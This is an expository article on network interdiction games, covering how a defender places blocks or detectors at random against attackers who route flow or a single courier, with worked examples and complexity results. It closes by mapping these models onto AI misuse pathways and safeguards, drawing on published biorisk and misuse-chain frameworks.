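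If the attacker can see the placement, the defender should block the wide road and one narrow road. The other eleven narrow roads are still open, so 11 units arrive. Blocking the wide road and an exit lets 12 through, blocking two narrow roads lets 28 through, and blocking two exits lets all 30 through.

If the draw is hidden, the attacker should fill every road and send 10 units through each exit. With fixed routes, he also has to decide which traffic uses which exit. An even division gives each exit the traffic from four narrow roads and 6 units from the wide road. This is how much survives each pair of blocks:

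| Blocked links | Re-routable | Fixed routes |
|---|---|---|
| Two exits | 10 | 10 |
| Wide road and one exit | 12 | 8 |
| Wide road and one narrow road | 11 | 11 |
| One narrow road and one exit | 20 | 19 or 20 |
| Two narrow roads | 28 | 28 |

The attacker can therefore secure 10 units if he can re-route and 8 if he can't. The difference comes from the second row. When the defender blocks the wide road and an exit, 12 units still reach the junction. An attacker who can re-route sends all of them through the two open exits, where he has reserved room for 20. If his routes are fixed, he loses the 4 units meant for the closed exit.

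The defender can limit the attacker to these amounts, but doing so requires a different plan in each model. Against re-routing, the defender blocks two of the three exits at random, so that each exit is open with probability 1/3. The attacker has at most 30 units across the three exits, so at most 10 arrive on average.

Against fixed routes, the defender should always block the wide road and put the other block on an exit chosen at random. Nothing then arrives by the wide road, and each unit from a narrow road gets through with probability 2/3, so at most 8 of the 12 arrive on average. The defender blocks the wide road every time because its traffic has no similar road to use.

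| What the attacker can do | Defender's best choice | Surviving flow |
|---|---|---|
| See the placement | Wide road and a narrow road | 11 |
| Re-route within a committed flow | Two exits, chosen at random | 10 on average |
| Keep to fixed routes | Wide road and one exit, chosen at random | 8 on average |

A defender who picks the wrong model can lose more than randomising gains. If the defender expects fixed routes and blocks the wide road and a random exit, but the attacker can re-route, all 12 narrow-road units arrive, compared with 11 under the best fixed placement. Blocking two random exits limits the attacker to 10 in either model, so a defender who doesn't know which one applies may prefer that placement.

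Random placement gains little here compared with the limit of 3. The ratio of fixed to random is 11/10 if the attacker can re-route and 11/8 if he can't.

### How far apart the two models can be

Bertsimas and colleagues also bound the difference between the two random values:

flow surviving random placement, re-routable ≤ Γ × flow surviving random placement, fixed routes.

For Γ = 1, this gives the equality above. For Γ = 2, re-routing can at most double what gets through.

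The capped flow gives this bound too. If the guarantee G is less than the cap θ, the earlier argument produced a fixed placement that leaves only G, so all the values are equal. Now suppose that G is at least θ. If a smallest cut has fewer than Γ links wider than the cap but at least one, blocking them all leaves at most V − θ. If it has none, the cap doesn't reduce the largest flow, and Bertsimas and colleagues show that the best random placement then leaves exactly G, which is no more than V − θ. In both cases, an attacker who can re-route gets at most

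V − θ = G + (Γ − 1)θ ≤ ΓG.

An attacker with fixed routes can secure G, so the ratio can't exceed Γ.

One network comes close to the bound for Γ = 2. Twelve feeders of capacity 1 lead from the start to a junction with two unlimited exits, and a trunk road of capacity 24 leads from the start to a depot. From the depot, an unlimited road goes directly to the target and a road of capacity 12 goes to the junction. The attacker fills the feeders and the trunk road, then sends 12 units from the depot directly to the target and the other 12 to the junction. The junction receives 24 units in total, and the attacker sends 12 through each exit.

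Suppose the defender blocks the trunk and one of these exits. If the attacker can re-route, all 12 feeder units fit through the other exit, because he had reserved room there for the trunk traffic that is now blocked. The defender's best choice is then to block the trunk and a feeder, which leaves 11 units. The best fixed placement also leaves 11, so randomising gains nothing. If the attacker's routes are fixed, half the feeder traffic is meant for each exit, so blocking the trunk and an exit chosen by coin toss leaves 6 units.

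The ratio in this network is 11/6, and it approaches 2 as we add feeders and enlarge the trunk and the connecting road in proportion. The whole value of random placement here depends on whether the attacker can redirect traffic at the junction.

### How an attacker can hedge

An attacker who has to commit can protect himself by dividing the traffic over routes that share no link. If he sends equal amounts along k such routes, one block stops at most 1/k of the total. A flow made up of such groups of k routes is called a k-route flow, or a multi-route flow when k is not specified. Routes in different groups may share links.

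The idea came from communication networks in the early 1990s. Du and Chandrasekaran (2005), in *The Multiroute Maximum Flow Problem Revisited*, describe a sender who puts copies of the same data on m separate routes, so that the whole message arrives even if m − 1 links fail. A smuggler who divides a cargo equally among m routes gets only 1/m of it through if m − 1 routes are blocked.

Bagchi, Chaudhary and colleagues (2004), in *A Simple Combinatorial Proof of Duality of Multiroute Flows and Cuts*, prove that a flow of size V without cycles is a k-route flow exactly when no link carries more than V/k. The attacker can therefore cap each link at V/k, find an ordinary flow of size V, and divide it into groups of k separate routes afterwards, instead of searching for those groups from the start.

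The requirement can waste a lot of capacity. In an example from Bagchi and colleagues, a cut consists of one link of capacity 1 and another of capacity 100. An ordinary flow can send 101 units across the cut, but a 2-route flow can send only 2, because each unit on the larger link must be paired with a unit on the smaller one.

The attacker needs groups of Γ + 1 routes to be safe against Γ blocks, since Γ blocks could cut every route in a smaller group. If V is the size of the largest (Γ + 1)-route flow, each link carries at most V/(Γ + 1). Γ blocks therefore destroy at most ΓV/(Γ + 1), so at least V/(Γ + 1) survives.

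This guarantee is useful only if V isn't too small. Bagchi and colleagues prove a counterpart of the max-flow min-cut theorem, under which some cut limits the largest (Γ + 1)-route flow. In that cut, at most Γ of the widest links carry a full share of V/(Γ + 1) each, and the flow fills all the others to capacity. If the defender blocks those widest links, the rest of the cut can carry no more than V, so the best fixed placement leaves at most V. Since an attacker who has to commit can secure V/(Γ + 1), he gets at least 1/(Γ + 1) of what he could have sent if he had seen the placement.

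The attacker therefore also gets at least that share of the best possible committed flow, a result that Disser and Matuschke credit to Baffier and colleagues. The argument is also a second proof of the Γ + 1 limit, since random placement can't reduce what the attacker can guarantee himself by hedging.

In the network with twelve narrow roads and one wide one, the attacker needs a 3-route flow. Du and Chandrasekaran find such flows by lowering a cap on all the links until the largest flow is exactly three times the cap. With a cap of 30, the flow is 30, and a third of that, 10, becomes the next cap. The narrow roads then carry 12 units and the wide road carries 10, for a total of 22, which is less than three times the cap. Lowering the cap further reduces only the flow on the wide road, which stays equal to the cap. The total is therefore three times the cap when 12 + cap = 3 × cap, which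 gives a cap of 6 and a flow of 18.

Two blocks destroy at most 12 of these 18 units, so at least 6 survive whichever routes the attacker chooses. His best guarantee with fixed routes is 8, which he gets by sending the full 30 units and splitting the traffic from each road evenly over the exits. The guaranteed 6 is three quarters of that, well above a third. The same cap also solves the auxiliary problem for this network, and Bertsimas and colleagues prove that for Γ = 2 the solution to that problem always guarantees at least three quarters of the best fixed-route value.

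## A single attacker on one hidden route

An attacker with a divisible cargo can hedge by sending part of it along each of several routes. A lone courier has to take one route and either arrives or doesn't, so the courier can only choose the probability of taking each route.

*Effects of a Player's Awareness of Information Acquisition* (Hohzaki and Tanaka, 2017) traces games of this kind to Morse and Kimball's textbook *Methods of Operations Research*, in which aircraft watch for submarines passing through straits. In *Detecting Network Intrusion via Sampling* (2003), an intruder picks a path for a packet through a computer network, and the operator can examine only a sample of the packets on some of the links.

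*Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction* describes the version that is simplest to solve. The attacker picks a route and the defender picks one link to inspect, and neither sees the other's choice. If the attacker's route includes the inspected link e, the defender detects him with probability p(e), which both sides know. The attacker tries to minimize the overall probability of detection, and the defender tries to maximize it.

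### Turning detection probabilities into capacities

Suppose the attacker takes each route P with probability y(P), and let y(e) be the total probability of all the routes that use link e. A defender who inspects link e then catches him with probability p(e) × y(e). If the defender knows the attacker's probabilities, the best link to inspect is the one where this product is largest. Call that largest product d. The attacker wants d to be as small as possible, and for every link

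p(e) × y(e) ≤ d, or equivalently y(e)/d ≤ 1/p(e).

Now treat y(P)/d as an amount of flow on route P. No link carries more than 1/p(e), so 1/p(e) acts as the link's capacity. The route probabilities add up to 1, so the total flow is 1/d. Making d as small as possible is therefore the same as making the flow as large as possible. If F is the maximum flow with these capacities,

probability of detection under best play = 1/F.

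A link's capacity falls as its detector improves, from 10 at a detection probability of 0.1 to 1.11 at 0.9. Machado and Sinotti (2004), in *Conflito em redes*, compare this effect to congestion, which builds up where detection is likely and pushes the attacker elsewhere. A link where the defender can never detect anyone has unlimited capacity. If a whole route consists of such links, F is infinite and the attacker is safe.

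The maximum flow also gives the attacker's strategy, which is to take each route with a probability equal to its share of the flow. The defender inspects only the links in the smallest cut, each with probability 1/(p(e) × F), which is the link's share of the cut's capacity. Nehme (2009) points out in *Two-Person Games for Stochastic Network Interdiction* that these inspection probabilities are inversely proportional to the detection probabilities.

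Neither side can improve on a detection probability of 1/F. The attacker crosses any link e with probability at most 1/(p(e) × F), so a defender who inspects it catches him with probability at most 1/F. Every route crosses the cut at least once, and at each crossing the defender is there with probability 1/(p(e) × F) and detects the attacker with probability p(e), so each crossing adds 1/F to the detection probability. A route that crosses the cut twice has a detection probability of 2/F.

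With perfect detectors, every capacity is 1 and F is the number of links in the smallest cut. *Adversary Games in Secure/Reliable Network Routing* (Calinescu, Kapoor and colleagues, 2012) works through this case for a sender whose messages an intruder wants to intercept. If the smallest cut has five links, the sender picks at random, with equal probability, among five routes that share no link, and the intruder picks the same way among the five links of the cut. The intruder then intercepts one message in five on average.

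### Three roads with unequal detectors

Three separate roads cross a border. An inspector detects a smuggler with probability 0.9 on road 1, 0.6 on road 2 and 0.3 on road 3. The capacities are 1.11, 1.67 and 3.33, which sum to F = 6.11, so the detection probability under best play is 1/6.11, or about 0.16.

The defender inspects road 1 with probability 1.11/6.11 = 0.18, road 2 with probability 0.27 and road 3 with probability 0.55. The smuggler uses the roads with the same probabilities. On average, the defender catches 9 of every 55 smugglers. The table compares this plan with three others.

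| Inspection plan | Detection on road 1 | Detection on road 2 | Detection on road 3 | Detection if the smuggler picks the safest road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always road 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Better detectors more often (0.50, 0.33, 0.17) | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| All roads equally often | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Weaker detectors more often (0.18, 0.27, 0.55) | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

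The defender does best when all three roads are equally risky for the smuggler. The smuggler takes the road with the lowest overall risk, so extra risk on the other two doesn't help the defender. The inspector therefore has to go most often to the road where inspections work least well, and a road where the detector works half as well needs twice as many inspections.

As in the two-road game, an inspector who always stays on the same road catches nobody if the smuggler knows which road it is, however good the detector is. The only exception is when the inspector is on a link that every route crosses. If the inspector knows the smuggler's road in advance, the smuggler's best choice is road 3, where his probability of being detected is 0.30 instead of 0.16.

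Random inspection helps the defender here, but 84 per cent of smugglers still get through. Better equipment would help most on road 3, where inspections are least likely to detect smugglers. Raising the detection probability there by 0.1 would increase the overall chance of detection from 0.164 to 0.189, while the same improvement would increase it to only 0.170 on road 2 or 0.167 on road 1.

Now suppose the three roads meet at a river with two bridges, where the detection probabilities are 0.5 and 0.4. The bridges have capacities of 2 and 2.5, a total of 4.5, so they form a smaller cut than the roads. The defender should stop inspecting the roads, including the one with the 0.9 detector, and inspect the bridges with probabilities 0.44 and 0.56. The chance of detection rises to 1/4.5, or 0.22.

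### Where part of the plan should be fixed

With two inspectors on different roads, the defender can raise the chance of detection to at most 0.30. Doubling it to 0.33 would require inspecting road 3 with probability 1.09, which is impossible. The defender does best by posting one inspector permanently on road 3 and moving the other between roads 1 and 2, for example with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. The smuggler then takes road 3, where his risk is 0.30, compared with 0.36 on each of the others. Nehme notes that the minimum-cut method extends to several inspections only under certain conditions.

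A fixed plan can also be best if the smuggler can't choose routes freely. Machado and Sinotti study traffickers who must use each origin and destination with a set frequency, because drugs come from certain places and customers live in others. Suppose a third of shipments must start in each of three towns, one on each road. The defender should inspect road 1 every time, which catches 1/3 × 0.9 = 0.30 of the shipments, and can announce this because the traffickers can't move their traffic to another road. For larger networks, Machado and Sinotti find the traffickers' best plan by solving a series of maximum-flow problems with tighter and tighter limits.

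The defender may also want the attacker to see part of the plan. Nehme studies where to put radiation detectors at border checkpoints to catch nuclear smugglers. The smuggler sees all the detectors in one version of the model, none in another, and only some in a third. The third version could represent decoys or upgrades to existing equipment.

### Several sensors and several targets

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks*, study a defender who can watch many links at once. The defender chooses which links get sensors, and of which type, within limits on cost, computing capacity and false alarms. Each sensor on the attacker's route has its own chance of detecting him. The attacker may go after several targets at the same time but takes at most one route to each, so the model doesn't cover repeated attempts on a single target.

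Lin and colleagues keep this model and compare three cases: the defender and attacker choose at the same time, the attacker sees where the safeguards are placed, or the attacker knows the probability of each placement but not which one was drawn.

In the smallest example, two separate routes lead to two different targets, and the defender has one perfect sensor. An undetected attack gives the attacker 3 and the defender −1. A detected attack gives the attacker −1 and the defender 1.

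In simultaneous play, no pair of fixed choices is stable, because the attacker avoids the sensor and the defender wants to move it to the target he attacks, as in the two-road game. If the defender instead places the sensor by tossing a fair coin, each attack is worth 1 to the attacker on average, so he attacks both targets, and neither side can gain by changing its own plan. Lin and colleagues prove that their model always has such an equilibrium if both sides may randomise.

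If the attacker can see the sensor, he attacks only the other target, so he gets 3 and the defender gets −1. With the coin toss, he attacks both targets, so he gets 2 and the defender gets 0. As with the two convoys on two roads, the coin toss doesn't reduce the number of successes, which is one in both cases. The defender gains only from the extra attack that fails, so a defender who cares only about successful attacks gains nothing. But if the attacker can take only one route, the coin toss halves his chance of success.

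### When announcing the probabilities changes the result

In the game with one inspector, the two sides' interests are exactly opposed, so the chance of detection is 1/F whether or not the attacker knows the inspection probabilities. Lin and colleagues show more generally that payoffs are the same in simultaneous play as when the attacker observes the defender's probabilities, provided the defender's payoff is always −λ times the attacker's, with the same positive λ for every target and for both detected and undetected attacks. This holds for attacks on one route or several. The defender's gain from hiding the draw is then λ times the attacker's loss.

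When this condition fails, announcing the distribution can help the defender. Suppose the attacker in the two-route example can take only one route, and the defender loses 10 instead of 1 from an undetected attack on target 1. In simultaneous play, the defender still has to split the sensor's time evenly, because the attacker would otherwise prefer the route with less cover. The attacker chooses target 1 with probability 2/13 and target 2 with probability 11/13, so the defender has no reason to favour either route. The defender's average payoff is −9/13, or about −0.69.

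If the defender instead announces that the sensor will be on route 1 with probability 0.51, the attacker prefers target 2, which matters less to the defender. The defender's average payoff rises to −0.02, and the attacker's rises from 1 to 1.04.

The defender does better by announcing a probability even closer to 0.5. But at exactly 0.5 the attacker is indifferent between the targets, and if he picks target 1, the defender gets −4.5. If the attacker breaks ties this way, the defender has no best announcement, because 0.501 is better than 0.51 and 0.5001 is better still. Lin and colleagues prove that this can happen in their model. If the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour, a best distribution always exists, and announcing it gives the defender at least as much as simultaneous play does.

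For attacks on a single route, they also prove that the attacker never gets less from an announced plan, fixed or random, than from simultaneous play. With several routes, their proof needs another condition. The difference between the defender's payoffs for a detected and an undetected attack, divided by the same difference for the attacker, must be equal for every target. This condition also limits how much an announcement can change the payoffs. In the original two-route example, the limit allows the defender to gain at most 1, but the defender gains nothing.

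### How hard it is to find the best choices

An attacker who can see the sensors can find his best route quickly. His chance of escaping detection on a route is the product of his chances at each sensor. He has a 0.25 chance of passing two sensors that each detect him with probability 0.5, and a 0.30 chance of passing one that detects him with probability 0.7, so the route with the single sensor is better for him. If each link has length −log(1 − p), where p is its sensor's detection probability, the route with the best chance of escape is the shortest one, which standard methods can find even in large networks.

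The defender's problem is much harder. Lin and colleagues prove that finding the best visible placement is NP-hard, and so at least as difficult as the standard problem, even if the sensors are perfect and all cost the same. They tested a simple method that adds sensors one at a time, always choosing the one that helps most. Across 3,500 small cases, it fell short of the best payoff by an average of 43 per cent of the possible range. One likely reason is that the method stops when no single sensor would help, and a single visible sensor often achieves nothing because the attacker goes around it. Another method starts with sensors everywhere, removes them until the plan fits the limits, and then tries upgrades and swaps. It fell short by only 3.6 per cent.

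If the attacker sees only the distribution, his own problem is NP-hard too, even for a single route. This is because the defender draws the whole placement at once, so coverage on one link can depend on coverage on another. Lin and colleagues give an example in which every route has two stages, and the attacker goes left or right at each. Half the time, perfect sensors cover both left branches, and the other half, they cover both right branches. An attacker who goes left twice or right twice gets through half the time, and one who changes sides never does. If each branch were instead covered independently half the time, every route would be open a quarter of the time. Because of this dependence, no set of lengths for the individual links can give the right answer for all four routes.

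This problem doesn't arise when the defender inspects only one link at a time. The attacker can then meet at most one inspection, so his risk on a route is the sum of his risks on its links, and the safest route is again a shortest route. With several sensors, it is also NP-hard to find the defender's best reply to a random attacker or the best distribution to announce.

When the defender places sensors at random, the attacker's best route on average may not be the best against any single placement. Suppose the defender tosses a coin to put a perfect sensor on either route A or route B, while route C always has a sensor that detects 30 per cent of attackers. Against either placement, the best route is whichever of A and B has no sensor. But the attacker doesn't know which one that is, so A and B each get him through only half the time, while C gets him through 70 per cent of the time. If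 he found the best route against each placement and chose only among those, he would miss C.

Lin and colleagues compared methods for computing the attacker's best reply on networks of four to eight points. When the attacker could see the placement, the shortest-route method found the best reply in all 500 cases. Against random placements, that method found it in only 53.8 per cent of 3,000 comparisons. They then added up to eight candidate routes to each target, choosing the shortest ones after averaging the link lengths over the possible placements. The combined method found the best reply in 992 of 1,000 cases. These figures don't measure how much the defender gains by randomising, but they suggest that on small networks a defender can't rely on the attacker being unable to work out his best route.

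## Finding the best random placement

In small symmetrical examples, the best random placement is easy to guess. With two equal bridges, for instance, the defender can flip a fair coin to decide which one to guard. In an irregular network, the defender has to compute the probabilities. The difficulty of this computation depends on the budget and on whether the attacker can re-route.

### One block

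With one block, a random placement is a probability α(e) for each link e, and these probabilities add up to 1. In the linear program that Bertsimas and colleagues give for this case, the defender also chooses a weight ρ(e) for each link and a height π(v) for each point v. If u(e) is the capacity of link e, the program is

minimise the sum of u(e) × ρ(e) over all links, subject to

- π(w) − π(v) ≤ α(e) + ρ(e) for every link e from v to w
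- π(target) − π(start) ≥ 1
- the sum of all α(e) = 1, with no α(e) or ρ(e) below 0.

The height rises by at least 1 between the start and the target, so the α's and ρ's along every route add up to at least 1. Traffic on a route gets through with probability 1 minus the sum of its α's, so the route's weights, the ρ's, add up to at least that probability. No flow can therefore deliver more on average than the sum of capacity times weight, which is the quantity the defender minimises.

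In the network with ten feeder roads and two bridges, put the start at height 0, the target at height 1 and the junction at height h. Each bridge needs α + ρ of at least 1 − h. Any weight on a bridge of unlimited capacity would make the sum infinite, so the defender must block each bridge with probability 1 − h. That leaves a probability of 2h − 1 for the feeders, which need 10h between them. Weights make up the difference, and the surviving flow is

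10h − (2h − 1) = 8h + 1.

The probabilities of blocking the two bridges can't add up to more than 1, so h is at least 1/2. At h = 1/2, the defender blocks one of the two bridges, chosen by a fair coin toss, and 5 units survive. At h = 1, the defender blocks only feeders, and 9 units survive, the same number as with the best fixed placement.

This program has 27 unknowns and grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Its dual is the attacker's capped flow, so that flow gives the exact answer for one block. *Maximizing residual flow under an arc destruction* (Aneja, Chandrasekaran and Nair, 2001) gives a fast method for the attacker's side.

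### Two or more blocks

With a larger budget, the probability of blocking each link no longer determines how often the defender hits a route. Suppose the defender blocks each of two links on a route half the time. The defender hits the route half the time by blocking them together, but every time by alternating between them. The defender therefore needs a probability z(R) for every set R of Γ links.

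For the fixed-route model, where traffic is lost if any link on its route is blocked, the attacker's program is

maximise the sum of x(P) over all routes P, minus λ, subject to

- the sum of x(P) over the routes through e ≤ u(e), for every link e
- the sum of x(P) over the routes that R hits ≤ λ, for every set R of Γ links
- no x(P) below 0.

As before, x(P) is the amount sent along route P and λ is the largest loss. The defender's program, with a weight y(e) for each link, is

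minimise the sum of u(e) × y(e) over all links, subject to

- the sum of y(e) over the links of P + the sum of z(R) over the sets that hit P ≥ 1, for every route P
- the sum of all z(R) = 1, with no y(e) or z(R) below 0.

The earlier network with twelve narrow roads, one wide road and three exits has 39 routes and, for Γ = 2, 120 pairs of links. The best plan always picks the wide road and adds one of the three exits at random, so three pairs each have probability 1/3. This plan hits every route over the wide road, so that road needs no weight. It hits a route over a narrow road only a third of the time, so each narrow road needs a weight of 2/3. The total weight is 12 × 2/3 = 8, which equals the surviving flow.

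Larger networks have far more routes. A chain of 30 stages with two parallel links at each stage has 60 links and 1,770 pairs of links, but more than a billion routes. So with a constant budget, the defender's program has a manageable number of unknowns but may have too many constraints to write down.

The usual remedy is to solve the program with only a few routes, look for a route whose constraint the solution breaks, add that route and repeat. This search is an ordinary shortest-route problem when there is one block, but it is NP-hard when there are two, because a pair of blocked links counts only once on a route that contains both.

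### The mistaken proof and its replacement

Du and Chandrasekaran proved in 2007 that the search is hard for Γ = 2. That proof is sound, but they also concluded from it that finding the best committed flow must be hard. Researchers accepted this conclusion for ten years, and Bertsimas and colleagues relied on it for their theorem that the best random placement against fixed routes is hard to find for every constant budget of two or more.

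Disser and Matuschke found the flaw in 2017. Du and Chandrasekaran had used a general theorem that a fast search for broken constraints exists exactly when every linear objective can be minimised quickly under those constraints. A hard search therefore means that some objective is hard to minimise, but it might not be the defender's, which depends only on the weights y and not on the probabilities z. In fact, the defender's problem is trivial with two blocks on the networks in the 2007 proof, because those networks have a cut of two links and closing it reduces the surviving flow to 0.

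Disser and Matuschke proved a weaker result, that the problem is hard if the budget can grow with the network, even for networks with few routes. They also showed that finding the attacker's best flow in whole units is hard with two blocks, although Aneja and colleagues had solved that problem for one block. The original question, about divisible flows and a constant budget, was open again.

Matuschke settled the question in November 2025 by proving that the problem is NP-hard for every constant budget above 1. The proof starts from graph colouring, where the task is to colour dots so that no two dots joined by a line have the same colour. It uses a fractional version, also hard, in which a dot may belong partly to several colours.

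To test whether ℓ colours are enough, we build a chain with one stage for each line of the graph and ℓ parallel links of capacity 1 at each stage. At each stage, we label two of the links, one with each of the dots that the line joins. For now, we assume the defender can block two links together only if they have the same label. The attacker tries to send ℓ units and lose no more than 1.

Sending ℓ units fills every link. Blocking two links with the same label destroys 2 units, minus the traffic that uses both. The loss is 1 only if all the traffic on one link also uses the other, so each route must either follow a label wherever it occurs or avoid it. Two joined dots share a stage, where a route can take only one link, so no route follows both. The dots that a route follows can therefore share a colour, and the attacker succeeds exactly when ℓ colours are enough.

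For a triangle, which needs three colours, the attacker succeeds with ℓ = 3 by sending three routes. Each route follows one dot through two stages and takes the unlabelled link at the third. With ℓ = 2 there are no unlabelled links, and the attacker fails.

The rest of the proof removes the restriction on the defender. Matuschke adds traffic that runs through both links of each forbidden pair, so that blocking both links stops too little traffic to be worthwhile.

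### Why the fixed placement is easier to find

With a constant budget, the defender can find the best fixed placement by trying them all. For two blocks in the 60-link chain, this takes 1,770 maximum-flow calculations, each with the blocked links deleted. Finding the best random placement is harder, because to evaluate one, the defender must work out how an attacker with fixed routes would weigh every route's chance of survival. This is unusual, since allowing probabilities usually makes a problem easier by replacing yes-or-no choices with quantities that can vary smoothly.

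If the budget grows with the network, the fixed problem is hard too, but Wood's integer program for it stays compact. Matuschke proves that no compact integer program exists for the random problem against fixed routes, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

The difficulty disappears for a constant budget if the attacker can re-route. A linear program can then use one committed flow and one surviving flow for each placement, without listing routes. For the 60-link chain and two blocks, the program has about 106,000 unknowns, which is large but solvable. Its dual gives the defender's probabilities. Bertsimas and colleagues state that the problem is solvable in polynomial time for every constant budget, and *Adaptive Network Flow with k-Arc Destruction* reports the same result.

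### Good answers without the best one

The capped flow is quick to compute for any budget. Bertsimas and colleagues prove that the flow surviving the best random placement against fixed routes is at most

1 + (Γ/2 rounded down) × (Γ/2 rounded up) / (Γ + 1)

times the amount that the capped flow guarantees the attacker. The factor is 4/3 for two blocks, which the network with the wide road reaches exactly, 3/2 for three and 2 for five.

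Their proof also gives the defender a placement that meets the same bound. The defender always blocks the links wider than the cap in one smallest cut and uses the rest of the budget on randomly chosen wide links of another. This happens to be the best plan in the network with the wide road. According to Matuschke, every known guarantee worsens in proportion to the budget, but nobody has proved that a much better one is impossible.

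Large cases can also be easier in practice than the theory suggests. Mies and colleagues computed the attacker's best fixed-route flow by starting with a few routes and placements and adding others only when they would change the answer. They tested eight kinds of network, with up to 5,000 links, for budgets of 5 and 15. The method needed at most eight rounds, and no final solution had more than 20 placements that mattered. The capped flow was optimal in 13 of the 16 cases and fell short by about 12 per cent in the worst.

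In the same experiments, randomising gained little on randomly generated networks. In those 12 cases, the best fixed placement let through at most 3.75 per cent more than the best random one, and in seven of them there was no difference. The large gains came from a symmetrical chain in which every stage had one link that the defender could not block. There the best fixed placement let through 25 per cent more than the best random one with a budget of 5, and 233 per cent more with a budget of 15.

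### Prices instead of a budget

The problem also becomes easier if the defender can block any number of links but pays for each one. Dahan and colleagues study this version with fixed routes, for networks without loops. The attacker pays to transport everything he sends, and neither side sees the other's choice.

Suppose each unit is worth 1 to the attacker if it arrives and 1 to the defender if it is stopped. If the attacker sends more units over a link than the cost of blocking that link, the defender profits by blocking it. The attacker therefore limits the flow on each link to its capacity or its blocking cost, whichever is smaller, and looks for the most profitable flow within those limits. Where the blocking cost sets the limit, the defender's probability of blocking the link equals the extra profit the attacker would make if the limit were one unit higher.

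In the network with ten feeders and two bridges, suppose transport costs 0.2 per unit, blocking a feeder costs 2 and blocking a bridge costs 3. The attacker sends 3 units over each bridge. Another unit of room on a bridge would earn him 0.8, so the defender blocks each bridge with probability 0.8. On average, 1.2 of the 6 units arrive, which just covers the attacker's transport costs, and the defender spends 4.8 to stop the other 4.8 units. If blocking a bridge cost more than 5, the defender would block nothing, because an even split of all 10 units puts only 5 on each bridge.

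This version is easy because costs add up link by link, so the defender can work with a probability for each link instead of one for each set. The defender must still choose carefully which links to block together. If a route has two links, each blocked with probability 0.4, independent draws block the route only 64 per cent of the time. The defender can instead draw one random number between 0 and 1, blocking the first link if it is below 0.4 and the second if it is between 0.4 and 0.8. This blocks the route 80 per cent of the time, because the defender never blocks both links at once. Dahan and colleagues prove that a suitable combination always exists in their game. *Decomposition of Probability Marginals for Security Games in Max-Flow/Min-Cut Systems* (Matuschke, 2022) extends the result to networks with loops, where a single run of a shortest-route method is enough to find the combination.

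The 2022 paper also considers a defender who wants to deter attacks as cheaply as possible. Suppose a smuggler earns 10 from a trip, pays 2 in travel costs and loses 20 if caught. The trip stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught exceeds 8/20, or 0.4. If there are two bridges, one inspector can deter every trip by spending slightly more than two days in five on each, which leaves almost one day in five free.

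Prices control only the average number of blocks. In the example with transport costs, the defender blocks 1.6 bridges on average, so it must block both at least 60 per cent of the time, which is impossible with a single patrol. The priced version therefore suits a defender with a yearly budget better than one with a fixed number of patrols each night.

### Small maps and uncertain inputs

This difficulty doesn't matter for a small map. Twelve steps allow 66 placements of two safeguards and 220 placements of three. If the steps form four stages with three options each, there are 81 routes. For three safeguards, the defender's program then has 232 unknowns and 82 constraints, not counting the requirement that no unknown be negative. An ordinary computer can solve it almost instantly.

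A mistake in the map can do more damage than an imperfect calculation. Suppose the defender tosses a coin to choose which of two bridges to block, but the attacker knows of a third. The attacker sends all 10 units over it, whereas blocking a feeder would have let only 9 through. Had the defender known about the third bridge, choosing among all three at random would have cut the amount to 6.7. By comparison, when the defender uses the quick approximation to place two blocks, the amount that gets through is at most a third above the lowest possible amount.

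Gupta, Marathe and Vullikanti (2026), in *Robust Network Flow Interdiction Problems with Applications to Counter-Narcotics*, measured how much the choice of map matters for fixed placements. They generated 2,560 possible maps of cocaine routes between Colombia and Mexico and kept the 230 that best matched the estimated traffic through each region. The test was loose, since a map could be off by 50 per cent on average and still pass. The best locations to block differed substantially from map to map, most of all at small budgets. But at small budgets, a single placement chosen to limit the worst result across all the maps did almost as well as placements tailored to each map.

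A defender can take the same precaution with random placement. The linear program uses one set of probabilities z for all the maps, but each map has its own weights and route constraints. The defender minimises the largest surviving flow on any map. With three safeguards, twelve steps and ten candidate maps, the program has 341 unknowns.

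## Misuse pathways drawn as a network

To use these methods against the misuse of AI, a defender first needs to draw the routes to harm as a network. The start is access to an AI capability, such as explaining laboratory work or writing software. Each link is a step towards harm, and the target is the serious harm itself. The attacker is anyone who tries to get from the start to the target. The defender may be an AI developer, a government or a company that sells materials, and often several of them share the role.

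| In the network | In AI misuse | Where the fit is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Access to an AI capability | Some attackers don't need AI |
| Link | One step towards harm | Steps can repeat or change order |
| Route | A complete misuse pathway | Nobody has a full list |
| Target | Serious harm | Harms differ greatly in size |
| Capacity of a link | No good counterpart | Attackers can copy knowledge freely |
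| Blocked link | A safeguard that stops a step | Most safeguards stop only some attempts |
| Budget Γ | The number of safeguards the defender can run | Their costs differ |

The choice among the earlier models depends on the row on capacity. A lorry can take only one route at a time, but someone who obtains a plan can copy it for ten other people, so it makes little sense to measure knowledge as a flow. The defender can at least estimate the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The model of one attacker on one hidden route, with a detection probability on each step, therefore fits better than the flow models.

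That model assumes that detection ends the attempt. An inspector who finds a smuggler arrests him, but a chatbot that refuses a request usually leaves the user free to try other routes. The refusal therefore helps only if those routes are worse.

### Published maps

*Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis, 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides the path to a deliberate biological attack into two phases. In the planning phase, the attacker forms an idea, works out a plan and finds money. In the physical phase, the attacker acquires materials, works with them and releases the result. Batalis draws these steps as a line but warns that an attacker can go back, repeat steps or take them in a different order.

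In this map, a chatbot is one of several parallel links that supply information for the planning phase, alongside the attacker's own expertise, the internet and libraries. A perfect safeguard on the chatbot therefore removes only the advantage it has over the next best source. If an attacker would complete the planning phase with probability 0.5 using AI and 0.2 without it, blocking the AI reduces the danger by 60 per cent.

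*Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, by Anderljung and Hazell, gives a coarser map that covers every kind of misuse. In its three-stage Misuse Chain, people gain access to a capability, use it to cause harm, and then experience the consequences along with their victims. With sexual deepfakes, for instance, a developer can stop its model from producing the images, a social network can stop people from sharing them, and a court can punish those who made them. Punishment works by making people less willing to start. It doesn't block any link, because it comes after the attacker has reached the target.

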